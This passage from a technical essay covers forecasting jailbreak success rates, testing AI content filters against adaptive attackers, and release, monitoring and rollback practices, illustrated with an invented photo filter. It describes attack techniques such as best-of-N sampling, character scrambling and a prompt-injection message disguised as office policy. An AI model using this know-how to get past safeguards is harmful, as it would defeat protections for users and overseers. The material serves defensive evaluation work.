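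The obvious forecast is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of the measured points and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this often works badly and can even predict success rates above 100%. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and the slope at small k may differ from the slope at large k. They instead assume that the pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters α and β to the number of successes for each request. The forecast is then

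$$S(k) = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. They also spend more of the test's attempts on the requests that have succeeded least, since those matter most at large k.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same assumption to extend a measured rate at n attempts to a larger number N:

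$$S(N) \approx 1-\bigl(1-S(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6.05 at worst. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points on average. It gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of succeeding later, so it tends to underestimate the danger.

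They also found that an attack that looks weaker on the first attempt can be more dangerous over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request succeeded less often than a trained attack program on one attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

Forecasts that extrapolate further have been less accurate. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate. When forecasting from 100 attempts to 10,000 on two small open models, the beta method misjudged the share of requests that had not yet succeeded by factors of about 1.7 and 2, compared with 1.2 for a method that allows for the drift. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the beta distribution fitted poorly because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never did. The formula also implies that every request eventually succeeds. A hundred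 failures can't distinguish a request that will never succeed from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge the main restriction, which is that each attempt must be a fresh draw with a fixed probability. This excludes attackers who revise their prompts after reading the replies.

### Forecasts from the most dangerous queries

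Fitting α requires successful attacks, and there may be none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer. A query that the model refused may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing one. In most of their misuse experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling millions of answers.

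Let q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the upper tail follows

$$-\ln q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

Jones and colleagues fit C and c to the ten highest probabilities in the test. If the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer.

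They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries was too low in 72%. But the average error across these settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average and the first 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of over 1,000 on average.

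The method assumes that the test reaches far enough into the tail to reveal its shape, and that later queries come from the same source. In the misuse tests, a language model wrote all the queries from fixed instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, but did not test this case.

### Estimating how many types remain undiscovered

A tester may also want to know how likely the next attack is to be of an entirely new type. Software testers face this question in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the tested program as a species, and borrows a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed:

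$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of inputs so far, f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, and Û estimates the chance that the next input belongs to a new type. If we pick one of the n inputs at random and imagine that it came last, it would have been new when it arrived only if it is the only example of its type, and the chance of that is f₁/n.

In the example from *STADS*, 12 hours of fuzzing had produced 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input took, so Û, the estimated chance that the next input finds a new path, was 7 in a million. The next input can be no more likely to expose a vulnerability on an unexplored path than to find a new path. Even 7 in a million is not negligible at this speed, since another 63.6 million inputs could be expected to find up to about 447 new paths. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8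 in a million.

The formula assumes that inputs are independent draws from one source, and its guarantees are weak when the answer is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n for n inputs. With 63.6 million inputs, that means a typical error of 98 in a million, 14 times the estimate. The error will be smaller for most distributions, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error without some assumption about the distribution. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops alternatives with less bias or a lower squared error, though these also rely on a sample from the same source.

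For attacks on AI systems, someone has to decide what counts as a type. Suppose a contest produces 200 successful jailbreaks, and the organisers sort them into 30 types, 12 of which appear once. By the formula, about 6% of further successes would be of a new type. This figure rises if the organisers sort more finely, and it falls if participants copy a trick they saw online, even though nobody has searched more widely. For an image classifier, the closest match to a program path may be the pattern of which ReLUs are on, but in a large network almost every image probably has its own pattern, so the estimate would stay near 100%.

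*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that the estimate applies only to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. An attacker with a better search method would in effect draw inputs from a different distribution.

### Claims that a test can support

If 3,000 attempts to defeat a system all fail, its developer can report with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs drawn from a stated source, by a stated procedure, defeat this version of the system according to a stated judge. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend reporting a claim together with the confidence in it. Looking back after two decades, they deny having set one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible, and doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results now matter more.

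A developer can apply the rule of three to adaptive attackers by treating each attacker's whole campaign as one trial. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak. If they were independent and typical of some larger group, up to 1.6% of that group might have succeeded with similar time and rewards. At that upper limit, the 339 participants in the later public challenge would have found five or six universal jailbreaks. One team found one. This is only a rough check because the filter and the rules had changed, but the first result was not strong evidence that the second contest would find none.

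If a single expert team tests the system, the developer has no sample from which to calculate a rate. The developer can report only that this team found no successful attack on this version with the access, time, money and methods the team had.

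## Testing a defence before deployment

A developer deciding whether to release an open-world system must combine several kinds of evidence, none of which covers every input. Three published sets of recommendations cover much of this work. Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote mainly about image classifiers, Song and colleagues about open-world systems, and Nasr and colleagues about defences for language models. The protocol below puts their recommendations in order and adds steps based on the experiments and field records described earlier.

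### Nine steps in order

1. Write down the claim: the starting points, the permitted changes and the attacker. Carlini and colleagues recommend stating the changes and the attacker. Adding the starting points is an inference from Sehwag's results.
2. List the sources of starting points, from familiar data to noise, generated inputs and recorded live traffic. Song and colleagues recommend several unfamiliar datasets and corrupted versions of each. Generated inputs and live traffic are inferences from the face-generator attacks and the field records.
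3. Reserve some attack types and some sources that the builders never see. This is an inference from the hold-out benchmarks, which lose much of their value once defenders know the attacks.
4. Attack the whole system with full knowledge of how it works. All three sets of recommendations call for attackers who adapt to the defence.
5. Run sanity checks on the attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.
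6. Give an independent team a stated budget. Nasr and colleagues recommend human testers who know every defence in the system. Stating the budget is an inference from the statistics, because a failed attack means little without it.
7. Report every combination of source and attack, and judge the system by the worst one. This is an inference.
8. Measure the cost to ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs. Breaking the figure down by type of user is an inference.
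9. Test again after each change. This too is an inference, though Song and colleagues give related advice, to check a detector with several network designs and several sets of familiar data.

### An invented content filter

Suppose a photo-sharing service has a filter that publishes each upload, removes it, or sends it to a human reviewer. The builders trained the filter on photographs, and its detector should send anything else to a reviewer. The service and its figures are fictitious.

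Before any testing, the developer writes down a claim: the filter will wrongly publish at most 5% of the pictures from any listed source, even if an attacker knows the whole system and can edit a picture in any way that leaves its content recognisable. A picture is wrongly published if the filter should have removed it or sent it to a reviewer. The 5% limit is a policy choice, and setting it in advance stops anyone from choosing a limit to fit the results. The claim does not cover attackers who want harmless pictures removed, as in the experiment on Clarifai's model. Those attacks need a separate claim and table.

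The testers collect 1,000 starting pictures from each of five sources. Four contain prohibited material: photographs like the training data, recorded uploads from the past month, drawings, and the output of an image generator. The fifth is noise. Publishing noise harms nobody, but a filter that publishes it has a faulty detector, and testing for this takes little effort.

If testers use only the recorded uploads that moderators removed, they leave out every prohibited picture that nobody noticed. People should therefore also label a random sample of the uploads that the filter let through.

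The builders know about the photographs, uploads and noise, but the testers withhold the drawings and generated pictures. They also withhold edits that combine stickers, borders and rotation, because many of the advertisers' pictures that Yuan and colleagues found combined three or more changes.

For the small pixel changes, the testers use an objective with one term for the detector and one for the classifier. A working attack should succeed every time when it has no limits, so they then remove the limits to check that this one does.

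The independent team has five people, four weeks, all the code and parameters, and a large computing allowance. The allowance needs to be large because Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. When they attacked text filters, they gave their search program each filter's confidence score and decision after every attempt, and the independent team gets the same feedback.

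Someone also has to judge which attacks worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because the models used as automatic judges can also be fooled by adversarial examples. In the invented test, people look at each published picture and discard it if the edits have destroyed the prohibited content.

The table gives the share of starting pictures, in per cent, that the filter wrongly published. All the figures are invented.

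| Starting pictures | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Reserved edits | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs like the training data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Recorded uploads | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Drawings | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Generated pictures | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 41.0 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Real detectors have usually done far worse under attack. The figures are low here so that the average looks respectable.

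### How an average hides the failure

The average of the 20 cells is 3.7%, so the filter would pass if the 5% limit applied to the average. The filter fails the actual claim because the independent team got 41.0% of the generated pictures published. Weighting the rows by their share of ordinary traffic would hide this failure even more, since generated pictures may be rare today but would become more common once attackers learned that they work.

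With real data, the detector with the lower average miss rate can also have the higher worst-case rate. On unaltered images from six sources, the Mahalanobis detector that Song and colleagues tested missed 17% on average and ODIN missed 21%. A developer who chose by the average would take the Mahalanobis detector, even though it missed 76.5% of images from its worst source, compared with 30.3% for ODIN.

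The worst cell is only the worst of those tested. Without the independent team's column, the highest figure in the invented table would be 3.6%, and the filter would pass under either rule.

One result below the 5% limit is also inconclusive. The team got 4.4% of the recorded uploads published, but with 1,000 pictures the 95% upper bound is about 5.6%. To establish a rate below 5%, the testers would need to measure about 3.8% or less on 1,000 pictures, or use more than 3,000 pictures if the rate stayed at 4.4%. Even then, the bound would apply only to other pictures from the same source under the same attack.

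An attacker can also try every method on the same picture. For recorded uploads, an attacker who did this would get 9.3% of pictures published (the sum of the four figures) if each method worked on different pictures, and 4.4% if they all worked on the same ones. The testers should therefore also report, for each source, the share of pictures that got through in at least one version.

### The cost to ordinary users

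Suppose the filter sends 2% of ordinary uploads to reviewers. With a million uploads a day and half a minute for each review, the reviewing takes about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The 2% average can also mislead. If the filter holds back 14% of harmless drawings, people who post drawings wait for a reviewer seven times as often as the average user.

The builders could make the filter stricter until the cell for generated pictures falls below the limit. If that sent 12% of uploads to reviewers, the service would need about 125 reviewers a day. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with text filters. One successful attack was a short note claiming that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a tracking file. The note reads like ordinary office correspondence, so a filter could hardly block it without also blocking many legitimate messages.

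### What the release decision should say

A bare "pass" or "fail" would waste most of this information. For the invented filter, the decision might read as follows.

Version 7 does not meet its claim. An independent team with four weeks and full access got 41.0% of prohibited generated pictures published. The 4.4% result for recorded uploads is too close to the limit to be conclusive. Version 7 may suggest decisions to human reviewers, but it may not publish pictures by itself. Nobody has tested video or attacks on the upload software. This approval ends after 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model, the threshold or the list of prohibited material.

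The record of the decision should also name the person who made it. If managers release the filter anyway, they should state in it that they know about the 41.0% and why they accept it.

Repairing the filter by sending every generated picture to a reviewer would require a program to recognise generated pictures. Attackers would then try to fool that program, so the repaired filter would need a new test. Adding more filters has the same drawback. Nasr and colleagues also got past several filters in combination, though they consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

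Changes that seem harmless can also invalidate earlier results. When Song and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, as the familiar data, the share of noise images that ODIN missed rose from less than 15% to 100%. A team that retrains its filter on a broader collection of photographs could see a similar jump. After each change, the testers can first rerun the attacks that worked before, which takes little effort. They also need to try new attacks on the new version, because KataGo still lost to new attackers after its developers had trained it against the old ones. If the builders have learned which reserved edits worked, the testers must replace those too.

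### Official guidance and law

None of the main official documents on this subject requires tests from unfamiliar starting points by name, and they differ on adaptive attackers.

The US standards agency NIST revised its report on adversarial machine learning in March 2025. The report is mainly a taxonomy of attacks and defences, and following it is voluntary. NIST notes that stronger attacks have broken many published defences. It advises testing defences against strong adaptive attacks but does not prescribe a set of starting points.

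The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards are closer to a test protocol. Under these principles, a developer should state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan further assessments after deployment, and justify the conclusion. Much of that evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, so it can include adaptive attacks. The principles are voluntary, and the developer and the testers choose the inputs.

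Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which could cover some unfamiliar inputs. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no limit on the miss rate, or standard for how hard testers must try to break a defence. A developer could therefore cite a test against a weak, fixed attack as evidence, and an inspector would need another document to show that the test was inadequate.

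Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. A developer who follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted can presume that the system complies. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, but the work ran late. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amended text gives the date that applies to a particular product.

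Article 15 does not apply directly to either of the running examples. Filtering photographs for a social platform is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and cars come under separate EU vehicle rules.

Other rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, as well as reporting and incident response. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They write that new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. A company's commitments in its framework can therefore matter as much as the wording of the law.

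Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which includes testing and auditing among five proposed principles for US legislation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the proposal includes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. This would make the independent team a legal requirement, though lawmakers would still have to decide what the team must try.

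### How developers decide on releases

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of the largest AI developers' safety policies share. These include evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, and a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability for serious harm until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Models at the "Critical" level also require safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

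OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' account of the document, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and reviews alerts from employees' use, and outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

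OpenAI checks the barriers around its research models by having teams of its models try to escape or reach the internet, which resembles the protocol's attack on the whole system. Alerts from employees' use are weaker evidence about attackers. Most employees are trying to get their work done, so their use is more likely to reveal accidents than determined attempts to break the safeguards.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. For the invented filter, the top claim would be the 5% limit, supported by the list of sources, the results for each cell, the evidence that the attacks worked properly and the plan for changes. This structure makes gaps easier to notice because a reviewer could ask which evidence supports the word "any" in "any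 listed source". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of those older industries. It concerns the decision to continue a training run, so it is not yet a standard for releases.

Anthropic made a decision much like the one for the invented filter. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which look for dangerous requests and answers. The company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened the monitoring. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic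 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the six-week delay is separate and applies to the training of the next model.

The pause shows that test results can stop a valuable launch, which a written policy alone can't show. Outsiders can't tell which attacks the classifiers failed against, or what result would end the pause. OpenAI's rule leaves a similar question open, because the company decides what "sufficiently" means. Both companies could publish the miss rate in their worst cell without describing the attack that produced it.

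Outside assessors may reduce the need to take such judgements on trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. According to Johnson, Anthropic gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Such access suits the protocol's requirement of full knowledge, and an assessor with the right to publish has less reason to be lenient with the company. In a separate account of its outside testing, OpenAI describes having outsiders review how it evaluates and interprets a risk. Such a review could catch a missing source of inputs before anyone runs an attack.

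Boards can also delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board and helped develop the provable defence that Sehwag and colleagues attacked. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had asked for more data at other times.

### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

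A full table of results is expensive, and a small company may not be able to afford one. Much of the computing is manageable, however. In the invented test, running 1,000 steps of PGD on each picture takes five million steps for the whole column of pixel changes, a modest job for a small image network. The independent team costs far more. A developer can save money by running the tests most likely to fail first, because a single bad cell is enough to block the release. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since its inventors are often best placed to find its weaknesses. Spending beyond that should depend on how much harm a failure could do. An independent team of five working for four weeks may be too much for a spam filter and far too little for a filter meant to stop people building biological weapons.

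Outsiders can't check the quality of reserved attacks if the testers keep them secret, but publishing the attacks lets developers train the next defence on them. An outside body could hold the reserved set for several developers, publish a digital fingerprint of it before the test, and release the attacks when it retires them. The fingerprint would let anyone confirm later that the testers had not swapped in easier attacks. Developers can also learn about the reserved attacks from test results, so the testers should limit how many versions each developer may submit, or replace part of the set each time.

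The test attacks are secret only from the filter's builders. The attackers in the test know everything about the filter, so this secrecy is consistent with the rule that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

The most serious objection is that passing a test may do harm, because people will take it to mean that the system is secure. This has happened with fixed tests. Attacks from a public collection succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist instructions hidden in documents, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers think an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and they warn developers not to treat their attacks as a training target.

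Abandoning tests would not help, because the developer would then release the system knowing even less about it. But the objection is a good reason to report the claim and the result together. Reporting only that "the filter passed" will mislead people. "For each of five sources, an independent team with four weeks and full access got at most 3.5% of the pictures published" is harder to misread, and it helps a customer see what to ask next, such as whether anyone tested screenshots.

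### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

Some attacks will get past any test, so the developer also needs to limit the damage they do and find them quickly.

In a limited release, the new filter handles only part of the traffic at first. Suppose attackers have found a weakness, and one in 10,000 pictures the filter publishes is prohibited. Reviewers check 1,000 of these pictures a day, chosen at random. They have about a 10% chance of finding a prohibited one on a given day, so they need about ten days on average. By then, the filter will have published about 1,000 prohibited pictures if it handles nearly all of a million uploads a day, but about ten if it handles 1% of them.

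An attacker with a valuable method may save it for the full release, and the filter would then face an attack that never occurred during the trial. A trial without incidents is therefore better evidence that the filter can handle accidents and common tricks than that it can stop a patient attacker.

Monitoring should not rely on the filter's own scores, since a successful attack often makes the filter confident in its wrong answer. Random checks by people, complaints from users and unusual patterns across accounts give more independent evidence. When reviewers find a prohibited picture, the service should search for near-copies, because the advertisers whom Yuan and colleagues studied posted successful pictures repeatedly. The service then adds each new attack method to the test table as a column.

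Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the filter. The developer should decide beforehand who can order it and what evidence would justify it, and should keep the earlier version ready to run. Rolling back will also bring back the earlier filter's weaknesses, so the testers need an up-to-date table for that version too. The service must also recheck the pictures it published while using the faulty filter, since changing the filter doesn't remove them.

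If neither version is safe to use, the service needs a default. It could hold every upload for a reviewer, which is slow but keeps prohibited pictures from appearing. OpenAI applies a similar principle to its research models. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to halt, and also stops it if the control system becomes unavailable.

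These measures work best when mistakes are reversible and the developer runs the system. A photo service can delete a picture an hour after publishing it. A car that brakes for a logo on a motorway may cause a crash before anyone reads the logs, so its developer has to rely much more on testing before release. Developers who let people download a model cannot roll it back, because they cannot recall the copies.
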